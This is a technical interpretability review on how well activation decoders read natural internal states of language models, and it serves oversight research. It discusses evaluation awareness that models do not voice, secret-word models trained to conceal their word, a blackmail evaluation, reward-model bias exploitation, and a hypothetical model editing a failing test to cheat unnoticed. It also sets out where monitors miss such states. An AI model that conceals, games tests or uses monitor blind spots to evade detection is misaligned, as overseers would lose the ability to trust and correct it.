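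A linear probe can sometimes read a value from a curved representation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Yet a single linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). If the counts were evenly spread, that would mean a typical error of about 5 characters. A set of 150 probes, one for each count, also had a typical error of 5. A linear readout works because the curve keeps advancing in one direction as it twists, like a coiled spring, whereas a circle returns to its starting point.

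The model stores line width on a similar curve. In the Jacobian lens experiments, this state affected line breaks but did not appear in the lens. Curvature probably wasn't the reason, since numbers did appear once the experimenters asked about the width.

### Tests of decoders on numbers and dates

No published work appears to have tested whether an activation oracle or an NLA can read a weekday, a month or any other cyclic value from a natural activation. Tests on continuous values are few and coarse. Bazzani and Mossing sorted authors into three age groups and books written between 1700 and 1920 into three periods. An NLA can do well on such tests without locating a state precisely on a curve.

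Arithmetic provides the closest test. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reads numbers from activations with probes built from sine waves and extends the probes to days and months, so numbers too may lie on curves. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Qwen3-32B received arithmetic problems and an oracle had to predict the answer before the model wrote any of it. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem, with "10" and "12" coming up every time, even when the answer was −8369 or 138. The same oracles could detect a planted "pirate" vector when it was still too weak to visibly change the model's text.

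That contrast is only weak evidence that natural states are harder to read, because noticing that something is odd is a very different and easier task than naming an exact number. An earlier account of the experiments, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, cautions that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, which nobody checked. The model also may not have worked out the answer before it started writing, in which case there was nothing to read. Better training may not help much. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports only marginal gains in capability from giving oracles more layers, better training conversations and a different way of inserting activations.

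The oracle's mistakes don't look like they are caused by a curved representation. A decoder that misjudges a position on a circle should confuse neighbouring values, or mirror images such as Tuesday and Sunday, and its errors should change with the true value. An oracle that answers "10" and "12" every time is probably not using the number in the activation.

The weekday questions from Engels and colleagues could separate these explanations. A tester could give a decoder the activations at the end of prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and count how often it names each wrong day. If it mostly named days next to the correct one, such as Tuesday or Thursday instead of Wednesday, that would suggest it has trouble reading the circle. If it named the same day for every question, that would suggest the problem comes from its training. The 18 questions that Mistral 7B got wrong would be especially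 useful, because a decoder that read the activation should give Mistral's wrong answer, while one that reconstructed the prompt and did the sum would give the correct day.

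## Do decoders miss weaker states that sit beside stronger ones?

A decoder that describes an activation in a few sentences has to leave out most of its features, and is likely to leave out the weaker ones. This problem is separate from interference, which makes weak features hard to read, because even a decoder that recovered every feature exactly could mention only some of them.

### What a weak feature is worth to a description

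NLA training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Suppose that an activation consists of two features at right angles, one at strength 1.0 and the other at 0.2, and that the mean activation is zero. Its squared length is

1.0² + 0.2² = 1.04

If the description names only the stronger feature, the reconstructor can reproduce that feature exactly but misses the weaker one, which leaves a squared error of 0.04 out of a total of 1.04, or about 4%. The stronger feature is five times as strong but counts 25 times as much, because the reward depends on squared lengths. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, nearly eight times the weaker feature's share, so it can score well without ever mentioning that feature. If the weaker feature usually accompanies the stronger one, naming it increases the reward even less, because the reconstructor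 can learn to add it unprompted.

But long training might still teach the verbalizer to capture that 4%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward, which should help weak features late in training. If the reward is minus the logarithm of the error, cutting the error from 0.60 to 0.56 raises the reward by 0.07, while cutting it from 0.30 to 0.26 raises it by 0.14. The same feature therefore adds about twice as much reward once the description already covers the stronger ones.

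The format of the descriptions may matter more than the reward. To produce summaries for the first stage of training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of a text that matter most for predicting what comes next, in order of importance. The verbalizer's prompt also asks for four or five snippets. A feature that ranks tenth has no obvious place in such a list. Because the ranking is based on usefulness for prediction, the verbalizer may also learn to skip even a fairly strong state, such as a suspicion of being tested, if it rarely affects the next word.

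### Asking about the weak state directly

A decoder gains more from reading a weak feature when it is asked about that feature directly. An activation oracle learns from whether its answer is right, so a question about the feature at strength 0.2 counts as much as one about the feature at 1.0. The question also identifies the feature, so the oracle doesn't have to pick it out of thousands of candidates.

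However, the oracle can also guess the answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore put more weight on what a decoder mentions unprompted. In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian well before the reply. An oracle asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker could have said yes because the idea was plausible.

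As an invented example, suppose 10 of 100 activations contain a state. Free descriptions mention it for 3 of those 10 and for about 1 of the other 90, so about three in four mentions are correct. A direct question gets a yes for 9 of the 10, but also for 36 of the other 90. Asking directly therefore finds three times as many real cases, but four out of five yes answers are wrong.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested a direct question on a state with a known label. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. The sign tracked this classification fairly well. When the system prompt stated that the model was not being evaluated, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every test set.

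They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. The oracle had to answer whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They also tried a probe and the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation makes more likely. None of the three methods was trained on what the sign meant. The table gives the AUC just before the model began to reason. AUC is the chance that a prompt that led to the sign scores higher than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

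| Test set | Oracle | Jacobian lens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Median | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

These results are the best of many variants of each method, so they overstate how well all three perform. The BBH scores mean little, because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97. The order of the two options also affected the oracle's answers, and its best result came with "deployment" first. Donnelly and colleagues picked the best variant for the base model in the same way, and it reached a median of 0.58 without the oracle's training, so the training added little.

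The WildChat result is the most informative. The lens and the probe could both predict the sign from that token, so the activations held useful information, but the oracle did little better than chance even though the question named the state. The oracle is not always worse than the probe, since it did better on EvalAwareBench. All three methods failed on Triggers, possibly because the model had not yet formed a view. Donnelly and colleagues did not measure how strong the state was relative to the rest of the activation, so the oracle's failure on WildChat may have nothing to do with stronger neighbouring states.

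### Two secret words in one model

A better test of neighbours would use two known states in the same model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* includes a small experiment of this kind. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,400 conversations with the secret word "leaf" and 2,400 with "moon". Each oracle then received about 300 sets of activations from the model as it gave hints, and had to name the secret word. The table shows the average probability the oracles gave to each word.

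| Oracle's training activations | Model under test | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | One secret word | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Original model | Both words | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| "Leaf" model | Both words | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| "Moon" model | Both words | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The fine-tuned oracles kept their blind spots. Training on the "leaf" model cut the probability of "leaf" to about a fifth, and training on the "moon" model more than halved the probability of "moon". The moon-trained oracle still gave "moon" twice the probability of "leaf", so the results don't support the study's description of the two oracles as mirror images.

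The original model's oracle is more relevant here because it could read both words, and about equally well, when each was a model's only secret. With both in one model, it read "moon" about half as well as before and "leaf" about a tenth as well. We would expect two evenly matched words to each fall by about half, since the answer has room for only one. The much larger fall for "leaf" looks like a stronger state hiding a weaker one.

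A simpler explanation may account for part of this. Each training conversation concerned a single word, so the model may hint at one word at a time and choose "moon" more often. When it hints at "moon", the activations may contain little information about "leaf" for an oracle to miss. But this doesn't explain why the two probabilities add up to only 0.38. If every hint concerned one word and the oracle read it as well as before, they would still add up to about 0.6. The second secret therefore made the words harder to recover overall, perhaps because the fine-tuning encoded each of them less strongly.

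The effect was larger when the model wrote prescribed text without clues. In this setting, the original oracle gave "moon" a probability of 0.28 and "leaf" 0.09 on models with one secret. With two secrets, both probabilities fell below about 0.01. Nobody measured how strongly the activations represented either word, so the experiment can't show whether the words were hidden from the oracle or only weakly represented.

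### Evaluation awareness in ordinary transcripts

Evaluation awareness is a natural state that usually occurs alongside other strong states, because the model is also working on the task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used the NLA to describe each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to being evaluated in any of the 50 descriptions. The grading model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 hand-graded descriptions.

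More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, 2 (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. So the descriptions sometimes mention a state that the model doesn't express while it does something else.

The count is very sensitive, however, because one mention is enough. If a fraction r of the descriptions refer to an evaluation, independently of each other, the share of transcripts that count is

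1 − (1 − r)⁵⁰

For r = 0.001 this is 4.9%. A rate of 5% may therefore mean that only one description in a thousand mentions the state. This could happen because the verbalizer almost always leaves the state out, or because it very rarely mentions a state that is absent, so the comparison with ordinary transcripts matters.

The blackmail evaluation tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it, after it learns that the engineer is having an affair. The NLA detected the model's suspicion that this was a test less often than the model voiced it. Sampling explains some of the shortfall. If a remark takes up 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens misses it entirely about 60% of the time. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the tokens right next to the remarks, and the NLA's descriptions of those tokens didn't mention an evaluation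 either.

This is the clearest sign that a decoder misses natural states, because a model that writes down a suspicion must represent it somewhere nearby. The state may exist at only a few tokens, or it may also be present at neighbouring tokens where the decoder describes the engineer and the affair instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already computed a direction for evaluation awareness from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that did not. Projecting the activations at tokens whose descriptions omit the suspicion onto that direction would show whether the state was present there.

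They used the direction for steering instead. Adding it made the NLA mention evaluations more often on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Each addition was only a tenth as long as a typical activation, but they added the vector at every layer. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so the state may have been strong by the time it reached the layer the NLA reads. The result therefore may not show that the NLA can detect a weak state beside strong ones.

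### How many concepts are active, and do they compete?

The more an activation holds, the more a short description must leave out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates how much the J-space holds. The experimenters rebuilt activations by adding lens vectors until another vector helped less than a random direction would. In the middle and later layers, this took a median of about 25 vectors.

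The 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 concepts, because a single idea can occupy several vectors. After the model had read only the word "shark", for example, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". If the vectors come in groups of five, an activation holds about five reportable ideas, and an NLA's four or five snippets could nearly cover them. But if most of the vectors represent separate ideas, a description has to omit most of those ideas. A full description also has to cover the much larger part of the activation outside the J-space, although low-level features such as syntax dominate that part.

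The study reports some competition for entry to the J-space. Its main evidence comes from sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", where the experimenters filled the gap with a weighted mix of the input vectors for two country names. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied the mix from all one country to all the other. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mix. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to what one country alone would produce, then switched abruptly to the other at some threshold. The activation usually settled on one country even for the most ambiguous mixes.

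This is the closest thing to a test that varies the ratio of two known states, although the experimenters read the result by projection and with the lens, not with a trained decoder. It also shows how a tester could wrongly blame a decoder for missing a state. If someone mixed in 30% of "France" and a decoder at a later layer named only "Spain", the decoder could be right, because the model may have discarded the weaker country before that layer.

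Two countries in one gap are competing readings of the same word, though, and unrelated states seem to coexist more easily. When the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in the lens at a range of layers, and the model still copied the sentence as usual. A suspicion of being tested is probably more like the thought of citrus fruits than like a second country competing for the same word.

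### Describing the difference between two activations

If strong features crowd out weak ones, an obvious remedy is to remove the strong ones first. Subtracting a second activation that contains only the strong feature gives

(1.0, 0.2) − (1.0, 0) = (0, 0.2)

After rescaling, the decoder's input is then entirely the weak feature. For this to work, the strong feature must be nearly as strong in one activation as in the other. If it is at 0.6 in the second one, the difference is (0.4, 0.2), and the weak feature accounts for only a fifth of the squared length of the difference.

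In October 2026, Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with NLAs on four open models and 20 secret-word versions of each. They gave the fine-tuned and original models the same neutral prompt and had the NLA describe the difference between their activations. Fine-tuning had taught the models both a secret word and the habit of concealing it, so the difference contained two states. In three of the four models, descriptions tended to name the word and mention concealment at different token positions. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that one concept may dominate the difference and, because descriptions are short, "crowd out the other", but they did not measure the strength of either concept at those positions. Subtraction may therefore remove the strong features of the original context and still leave two new states, one of which hides the other.

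Further training can change whether a description mentions the secret word or its concealment. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave the NLAs a bonus for naming the secret word on six of the models and tested them on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while references to concealment fell by 9 points on average and by 56 at one position. The activations hadn't changed, so at least some of the missing words had been readable before the extra training. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because on Gemma-3-12B references to concealment became more common along with the right word, which rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. When the bonus was half as large, the Qwen NLA mentioned concealment at almost every position whatever the input, which made those mentions useless to an auditor.

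A minor theme can be overlooked in another way, as happened with models trained on harmful advice. The descriptions usually opened with the format of the text, such as the style of a blog post, and mentioned the subject of the advice only sometimes and in passing. An auditing agent that read them mistook the format for the main finding. Its reports averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for an agent with an activation oracle, 3.55 for one with a method designed for such differences, and 1.80 for one that could only talk to the models.

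The remedy needs a suitable second activation. For a fine-tuned model, the original model's activation on the same text works if the fine-tuning was light. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B no longer worked after heavy retraining on code. For a state that forms during one conversation, a tester would need a matching conversation without that state, which is hard to write unless the tester already suspects what the state is. Differences also produce false alarms. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the results for models whose secret was some other word, so a reading is weak evidence until a tester has compared it with readings from other models.

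### Splitting an activation into parts

Sparse decomposition needs only one activation. A tester can split it with a sparse autoencoder and pass the resulting directions one at a time to an oracle like those of Karvonen and colleagues, which rescales each one to the same strength. The work grows with the number of directions. An NLA writes about 500 tokens per input, so describing each direction in an activation with 50 active ones would take about 25,000 tokens.

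The parts may also not include the state of interest. In the audit of the Claude model that exploited biases in its reward model, the sparse autoencoder had a feature for adding chocolate to recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected those habits. A decoder could have described every part correctly and still missed the cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features generally support what NLA descriptions claim, but their check doesn't count the active features that the descriptions leave out.

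With an NLA, a tester could use a version that takes less work: subtract the reconstructor's vector from the real activation and have the verbalizer describe the remainder. If the FVE were 0.7, a feature that the first description omitted and that made up 4% of the activation's squared length would make up about 13% of the remainder's. Most of the remainder would still be reconstruction error, which is unlike the verbalizer's training inputs, so the method would first need testing on known states.

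### Reading more tokens

The stronger states beside a weak one change from token to token, so a state left out of one description may appear in another. Suppose descriptions mention a state at 2% of tokens. A sample of 50 tokens then has a 64% chance of producing at least one mention, and a sample of 148 has a 95% chance. At 500 tokens per description, 148 descriptions add up to 74,000 tokens of text for a single transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

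Reading more descriptions also turns up more false claims. The usual protection is to trust only claims that recur, but this discards many weak states that the decoder did name. Requiring two mentions among the 50 tokens lowers the chance of finding the state above from 64% to 26%. It also lowers the chance of accepting a false claim that appears at one token in a thousand, from 5% to about 0.1%. The stricter rule is therefore worth using when false alarms would do serious harm.

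Choosing the right tokens to decode may help more than decoding more of them. In the models with secret words, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found the word most reliably at tokens before the user's message, such as the markers that open a turn. If the word was missing at one of these positions, it usually appeared at another. The word may stand out there because the activations have little text to represent. These tokens would not help with a state that depends on what the user wrote.

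### Varying the strength of two known states

Apparently no one has published a test in which they planted two known states in one activation, varied their relative strength and checked whether a trained decoder could name both. In tests with a single planted vector, the planted state is usually the stronger one and the natural content the weaker. Rubin and colleagues, for example, used a vector four times as long as a typical activation. If the two are at right angles, the planted vector makes up 16/17, or 94%, of the squared length of their sum.

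Existing methods are nearly enough to test this. A tester could plant one concept at the length of a typical activation and a second at the same length, then at a half, a fifth and a tenth of it. The concepts should be unrelated (two countries would be too closely related), and a linear probe at the decoder's layer should confirm that the model has kept both. The tester also needs to plant the second concept alone at each strength, as a control. If the decoder names it alone at a fifth of the length but not beside the first concept, the stronger concept is causing the miss. If the decoder misses it in both cases, it was too weak to name even on its own.

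The tester could then repeat every run, including those where the second concept wasn't planted, and ask the decoder about that concept directly. The runs without it would show how often the decoder guesses. If the decoder leaves the concept out of its free description but answers correctly in both kinds of run, it can read the weaker state and just didn't report it.

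## What happens when a state is spread over features, tokens or layers?

A weak state can still have a feature of its own that a better decoder might find, but a distributed state may not. Its parts may be several features of the same activation, in which case a decoder can list them without identifying the state they form. The parts may also be at different token positions, where an NLA that receives one activation at a time cannot read them together. Or they may be at different layers, which is a problem for both NLAs and activation oracles because they normally take input from a single layer.

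### Naming the parts but not the whole

Suppose a model is fixing a program. Three features, each at strength 0 or 1, represent that a test is failing, that the model can edit the test, and that nobody will check the change. The state of interest, that the model could cheat unnoticed, holds only when all three features are 1. A decoder might write "failing test, editable test file, no review". Each part is correct, but an auditor who searches the descriptions for "cheat" would miss this state.

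NLA training does little to reward the verbalizer for adding the missing phrase. If the activation contains only those three features, naming them lets the reconstructor rebuild it exactly. Suppose the model has also drawn the conclusion and represents it as a fourth feature, at right angles to the others and at strength 0.5. This feature makes up 0.25/3.25, or about 8%, of the activation's squared length, but the reconstructor can learn to add it whenever the description lists the other three. Naming the conclusion helps only if the model sometimes has the three features without drawing the conclusion.

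A single unit is enough to compute the fourth feature:

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

This gives 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. A model has probably learned such units only for combinations that were useful in training. For any other combination, a decoder that names the whole might be adding its own inference, as with the two colours.

Identifying the components of a state may also not be enough to predict what the model will do. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors that each steer a model towards one task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated one. A decoder that named the two tasks would be right about each vector but wrong about their joint effect. Hewitt also trained a single vector that steers towards a different task at each of four lengths. An activation oracle that received only this vector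 could not tell the four lengths apart, because it rescales the vector. Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, so the results show that these effects are possible, but not how often natural features combine like this.

### Concepts that take several tokens

A concept such as "black hole" looks distributed because its name takes two tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B has to represent "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". The Jacobian lens, which has vectors only for single tokens, ranks "black" eighth. But "black" could equally be part of "black coffee", and adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" would not distinguish "black hole" from "hole black".

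Gong and colleagues' method, Concept Lens, takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete them into phrases, given the original text. It then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt, derives a vector from the resulting activations, and ranks the phrases by how closely their vectors match the original activation. They tested it on five models, using 2,400 fill-in questions with an unstated intermediate concept. The right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with another token-level lens. The figure for Template Lens, which scores a preset list of concepts, was 21.7%. These scores overstate how well a decoder would usually do, because a phrase counted if it reached the top ten at any of a range of middle layers.

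Most failures came from the search for candidate phrases. When the experimenters added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens, compared with 23.1 to 61.9% otherwise. Similarly, activation oracles often failed to write a secret word but then picked it from a list.

Another test suggests that models join the pieces of a concept into one direction. Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are normally single tokens and split each in two, such as "air" and "port". The vector they derived from the pieces was closest to the lens vector for the whole word in at least 98% of cases on every model. Using only the first piece, or averaging the pieces, reached at most 66.8%. A concept can therefore span several tokens of text without being spread over several features of the activation. The lens has difficulty with such concepts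 because its vocabulary contains only single tokens.

Activation decoders write whole phrases, so they don't share this limit. Neither does Oracle Lens, which trains extra models to produce free-form phrases from activations and to turn phrases back into vectors, much like an NLA. Gong and colleagues compare it with Concept Lens on expressiveness and preparation. Both can express whole concepts, but Concept Lens needs less preparation, with only light calibration for each new model. That doesn't make it more accurate. The 21.7% is Template Lens's result, so it doesn't show how well Oracle Lens reads activations.

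Concept Lens can also find a state that consists of a relation between parts. A model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two similar puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. The lens showed "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. The model can read the puzzle when it proposes phrases, so it could have detected the contradiction at that stage, but their ranking depends on the original activation.

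### Parts at different tokens

A model may hold two pieces of information at different tokens and combine them only at a later one. In one case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It had apparently worked out 491 while reading the question, so the two numbers were at different tokens. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception and incorrectness only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence an output, showed that the model drew on both numbers there, and more strongly on 491. The conflict may not have existed as a state at any earlier token, in which case even a perfect decoder would have found no conflict at those tokens.

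An activation oracle can receive activations from a whole sequence, so it could combine parts of a state that sit at different tokens. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on both single activations and sequences, and gave them the full sequence in the tests on models with secrets. But a single activation could do better when the secret was a word, and a shorter stretch of tokens could do better when it was the user's gender. The secret word is probably present at many tokens, so the extra activations may mostly add distractions. A single activation should do worse on a state whose parts sit at different tokens, but these tests don't include such a state.

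Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evidence for a state spread across tokens comes from a couplet they had Claude Opus 4.6 complete. The first line ends in "grab it", and at the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and planted the difference at the line break. When this difference was at least half as long as the activation there, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit". However, the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread across tokens, matter most at another layer, or be badly reconstructed.

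They also tried replacing the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. In Haiku, one token at the right layer holds enough of the plan to change the rhyme. The choice of layer is therefore a likely reason for the failures on Opus, although the two models may plan differently.

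The NLA read "rabbit" from a single token of Opus. If the plan also exists at other tokens, those tokens probably hold copies of it. Copies make a state easier to read but harder to change, because an edit at one token leaves the other copies intact. The failed edits are therefore weak evidence that the plan is hard to decode.

### States that appear at only some layers

Because the residual stream is a running sum, information that one layer writes remains until a later layer cancels it or stronger content obscures it. A decoder can read too early, before the model has formed a state, or too late, after the state has been cancelled or obscured.

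In the audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 version that exploited biases in reward models, reading from too late a layer seems to have hidden the most important finding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran NLAs on nine prompts at the token where the assistant's turn begins. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms for reward-model bias, and produced more of them as training went on. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model did not, although they often mentioned specific biases. Earlier research had also not found features for reward-model bias at later layers. So later layers seem to represent the particular habits that follow from the general idea rather than the idea itself. The evidence is limited to one model and nine prompts, and the count of matching terms also had an unexplained spike halfway through training.

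Training an NLA for every layer would take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning for one layer took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. At that rate, ten layers would take 5,760 GPU-hours, not including the supervised stage.

Activation oracles are more flexible because one oracle can read several layers, but Karvonen and colleagues' design supplies activations from only one layer per question. Their main tests used the middle layer. Bauer and colleagues gave their improved oracles more layers but found only marginal gains in capability.

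*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) goes further by giving the decoder access to the model's whole computation. The experimenters added a separate "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about what the assistant had done or would do. The observer is the same model with a small set of extra weights, so at every layer it can attend to what that layer computed for earlier tokens. The experimenters tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The table shows the mean AUROC.

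| Method | What it can use | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained observer | Transcript and the model's own computation | 0.907 |
| More capable outside model | Transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | The model's activations | 0.796 |
| Assistant, asked afterwards | Transcript and its own computation | 0.776 |
| Two other models with the observer's training data | Transcript | 0.684 and 0.647 |

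The observer outscored the oracle, as expected if single-layer decoders miss distributed information, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. The assistant has the same access to every layer as the observer and scored lower than the oracle, so access is of little use without training. The training data alone wasn't enough, since two larger models that learned from it did badly. An outside model that saw no activations also beat the oracle, which suggests that much of what the oracle missed was in the text. A fairer test would train two oracles on the same questions, one with activations from a single layer and one with activations from every layer.

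### Clean neurons and the crowded residual stream

How often natural states are distributed depends partly on how the model builds its activations. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, simple units that process one token position at a time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe each neuron as adding a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, to the residual stream.

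Several recent studies contradict the long-held view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative firing separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on how much weak firing is included and on what counts as one job. Earlier in 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

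Anthropic published similar results in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it fires for the author of a Gospel, though the two subjects seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret what neurons add, so their figure may miss concepts that the lens can't express.

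Even if every neuron had exactly one job, an activation could still be hard to take apart, because a decoder receives only the sum of the vectors the neurons add. Those vectors could overlap and interfere, like three directions in a plane. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because it is much more necessary in the stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, make the related point that even perfectly separated features would have to pass through the low-dimensional stream, where they can interfere.

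The number of active neurons shows how crowded the stream is. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If those neurons are spread evenly over the layers, about 190,000 of them have added to the stream by two thirds of the way through the largest model, where each activation has only 5,376 numbers. Even a decoder given every neuron's vector and a list of which neurons had fired would have about 35 times as many unknowns as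 equations.

A decoder doesn't need to recover each neuron, because the contributions of many neurons can add up to a single feature. If 100 neurons each add 0.03 in the same direction, the total is 3, far above the noise of 0.16 in the earlier interference example. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts suggest that something like this is common. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

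They also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds for Claude Haiku 3.5 too, the later NLAs probably missed reward-model bias because the idea had faded by then, not because the model had begun to represent it differently.

The findings on neurons are less reassuring about faint states, which may depend mainly on neurons that fire weakly. Tigges and colleagues report that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely a short description can predict its firing. Cammarata's estimates are also most sensitive to the choice of threshold when firing is weak.

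## Is the gap between planted and natural states due to encoding at all?

A decoder may score worse on natural states than on planted ones even if the model encodes both in the same way. Planted vectors are usually stronger and have more certain labels, which makes them look easier to read. Natural states are closer to the decoder's training data and can often be guessed from the surrounding text, which has the opposite effect. A gap in scores could therefore come from any of these differences, and the encodings could differ even when the scores are equal.

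### "Yes" answers and default guesses

Adding a vector can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) planted vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much this raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No" on two kinds of question: whether the model detected an injected thought, and unrelated questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was indistinguishable from zero. The "yes" answers were therefore no evidence of whether the model had detected the vector.

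The yes-or-no question also hid a real ability. When Hahami and colleagues asked which of several sentences contained the vector, their 8B Llama model was right about 88% of the time at the best layer and strength, compared with 20% for guessing. A general push towards "yes" can't raise accuracy on that question. Lindsey found no such push in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, so the bias may depend on the model.

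Decoders can have the opposite bias. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a sycophancy test, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUC was 0.83 when they compared its scores for "Yes" and "No" instead of using its answer.

A model may also detect a planted vector without identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) planted 821 concepts in two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without identifying its content, and that the vector produces correct names by steering the model's words. In line with this, correct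 names became much rarer when the researchers stopped adding the vector before the model replied.

The evidence for detection is not entirely secure. When Qwen was steered at one of the layers where the effect was clearest, it also answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues disagree about content, because their model's choices carried information about the specific concept, which a bias towards "yes" or noise would not produce. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering could raise a concept's probability without any recognition. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the steering vector before asking their question, but traces of it remained in the stored activations of earlier tokens.

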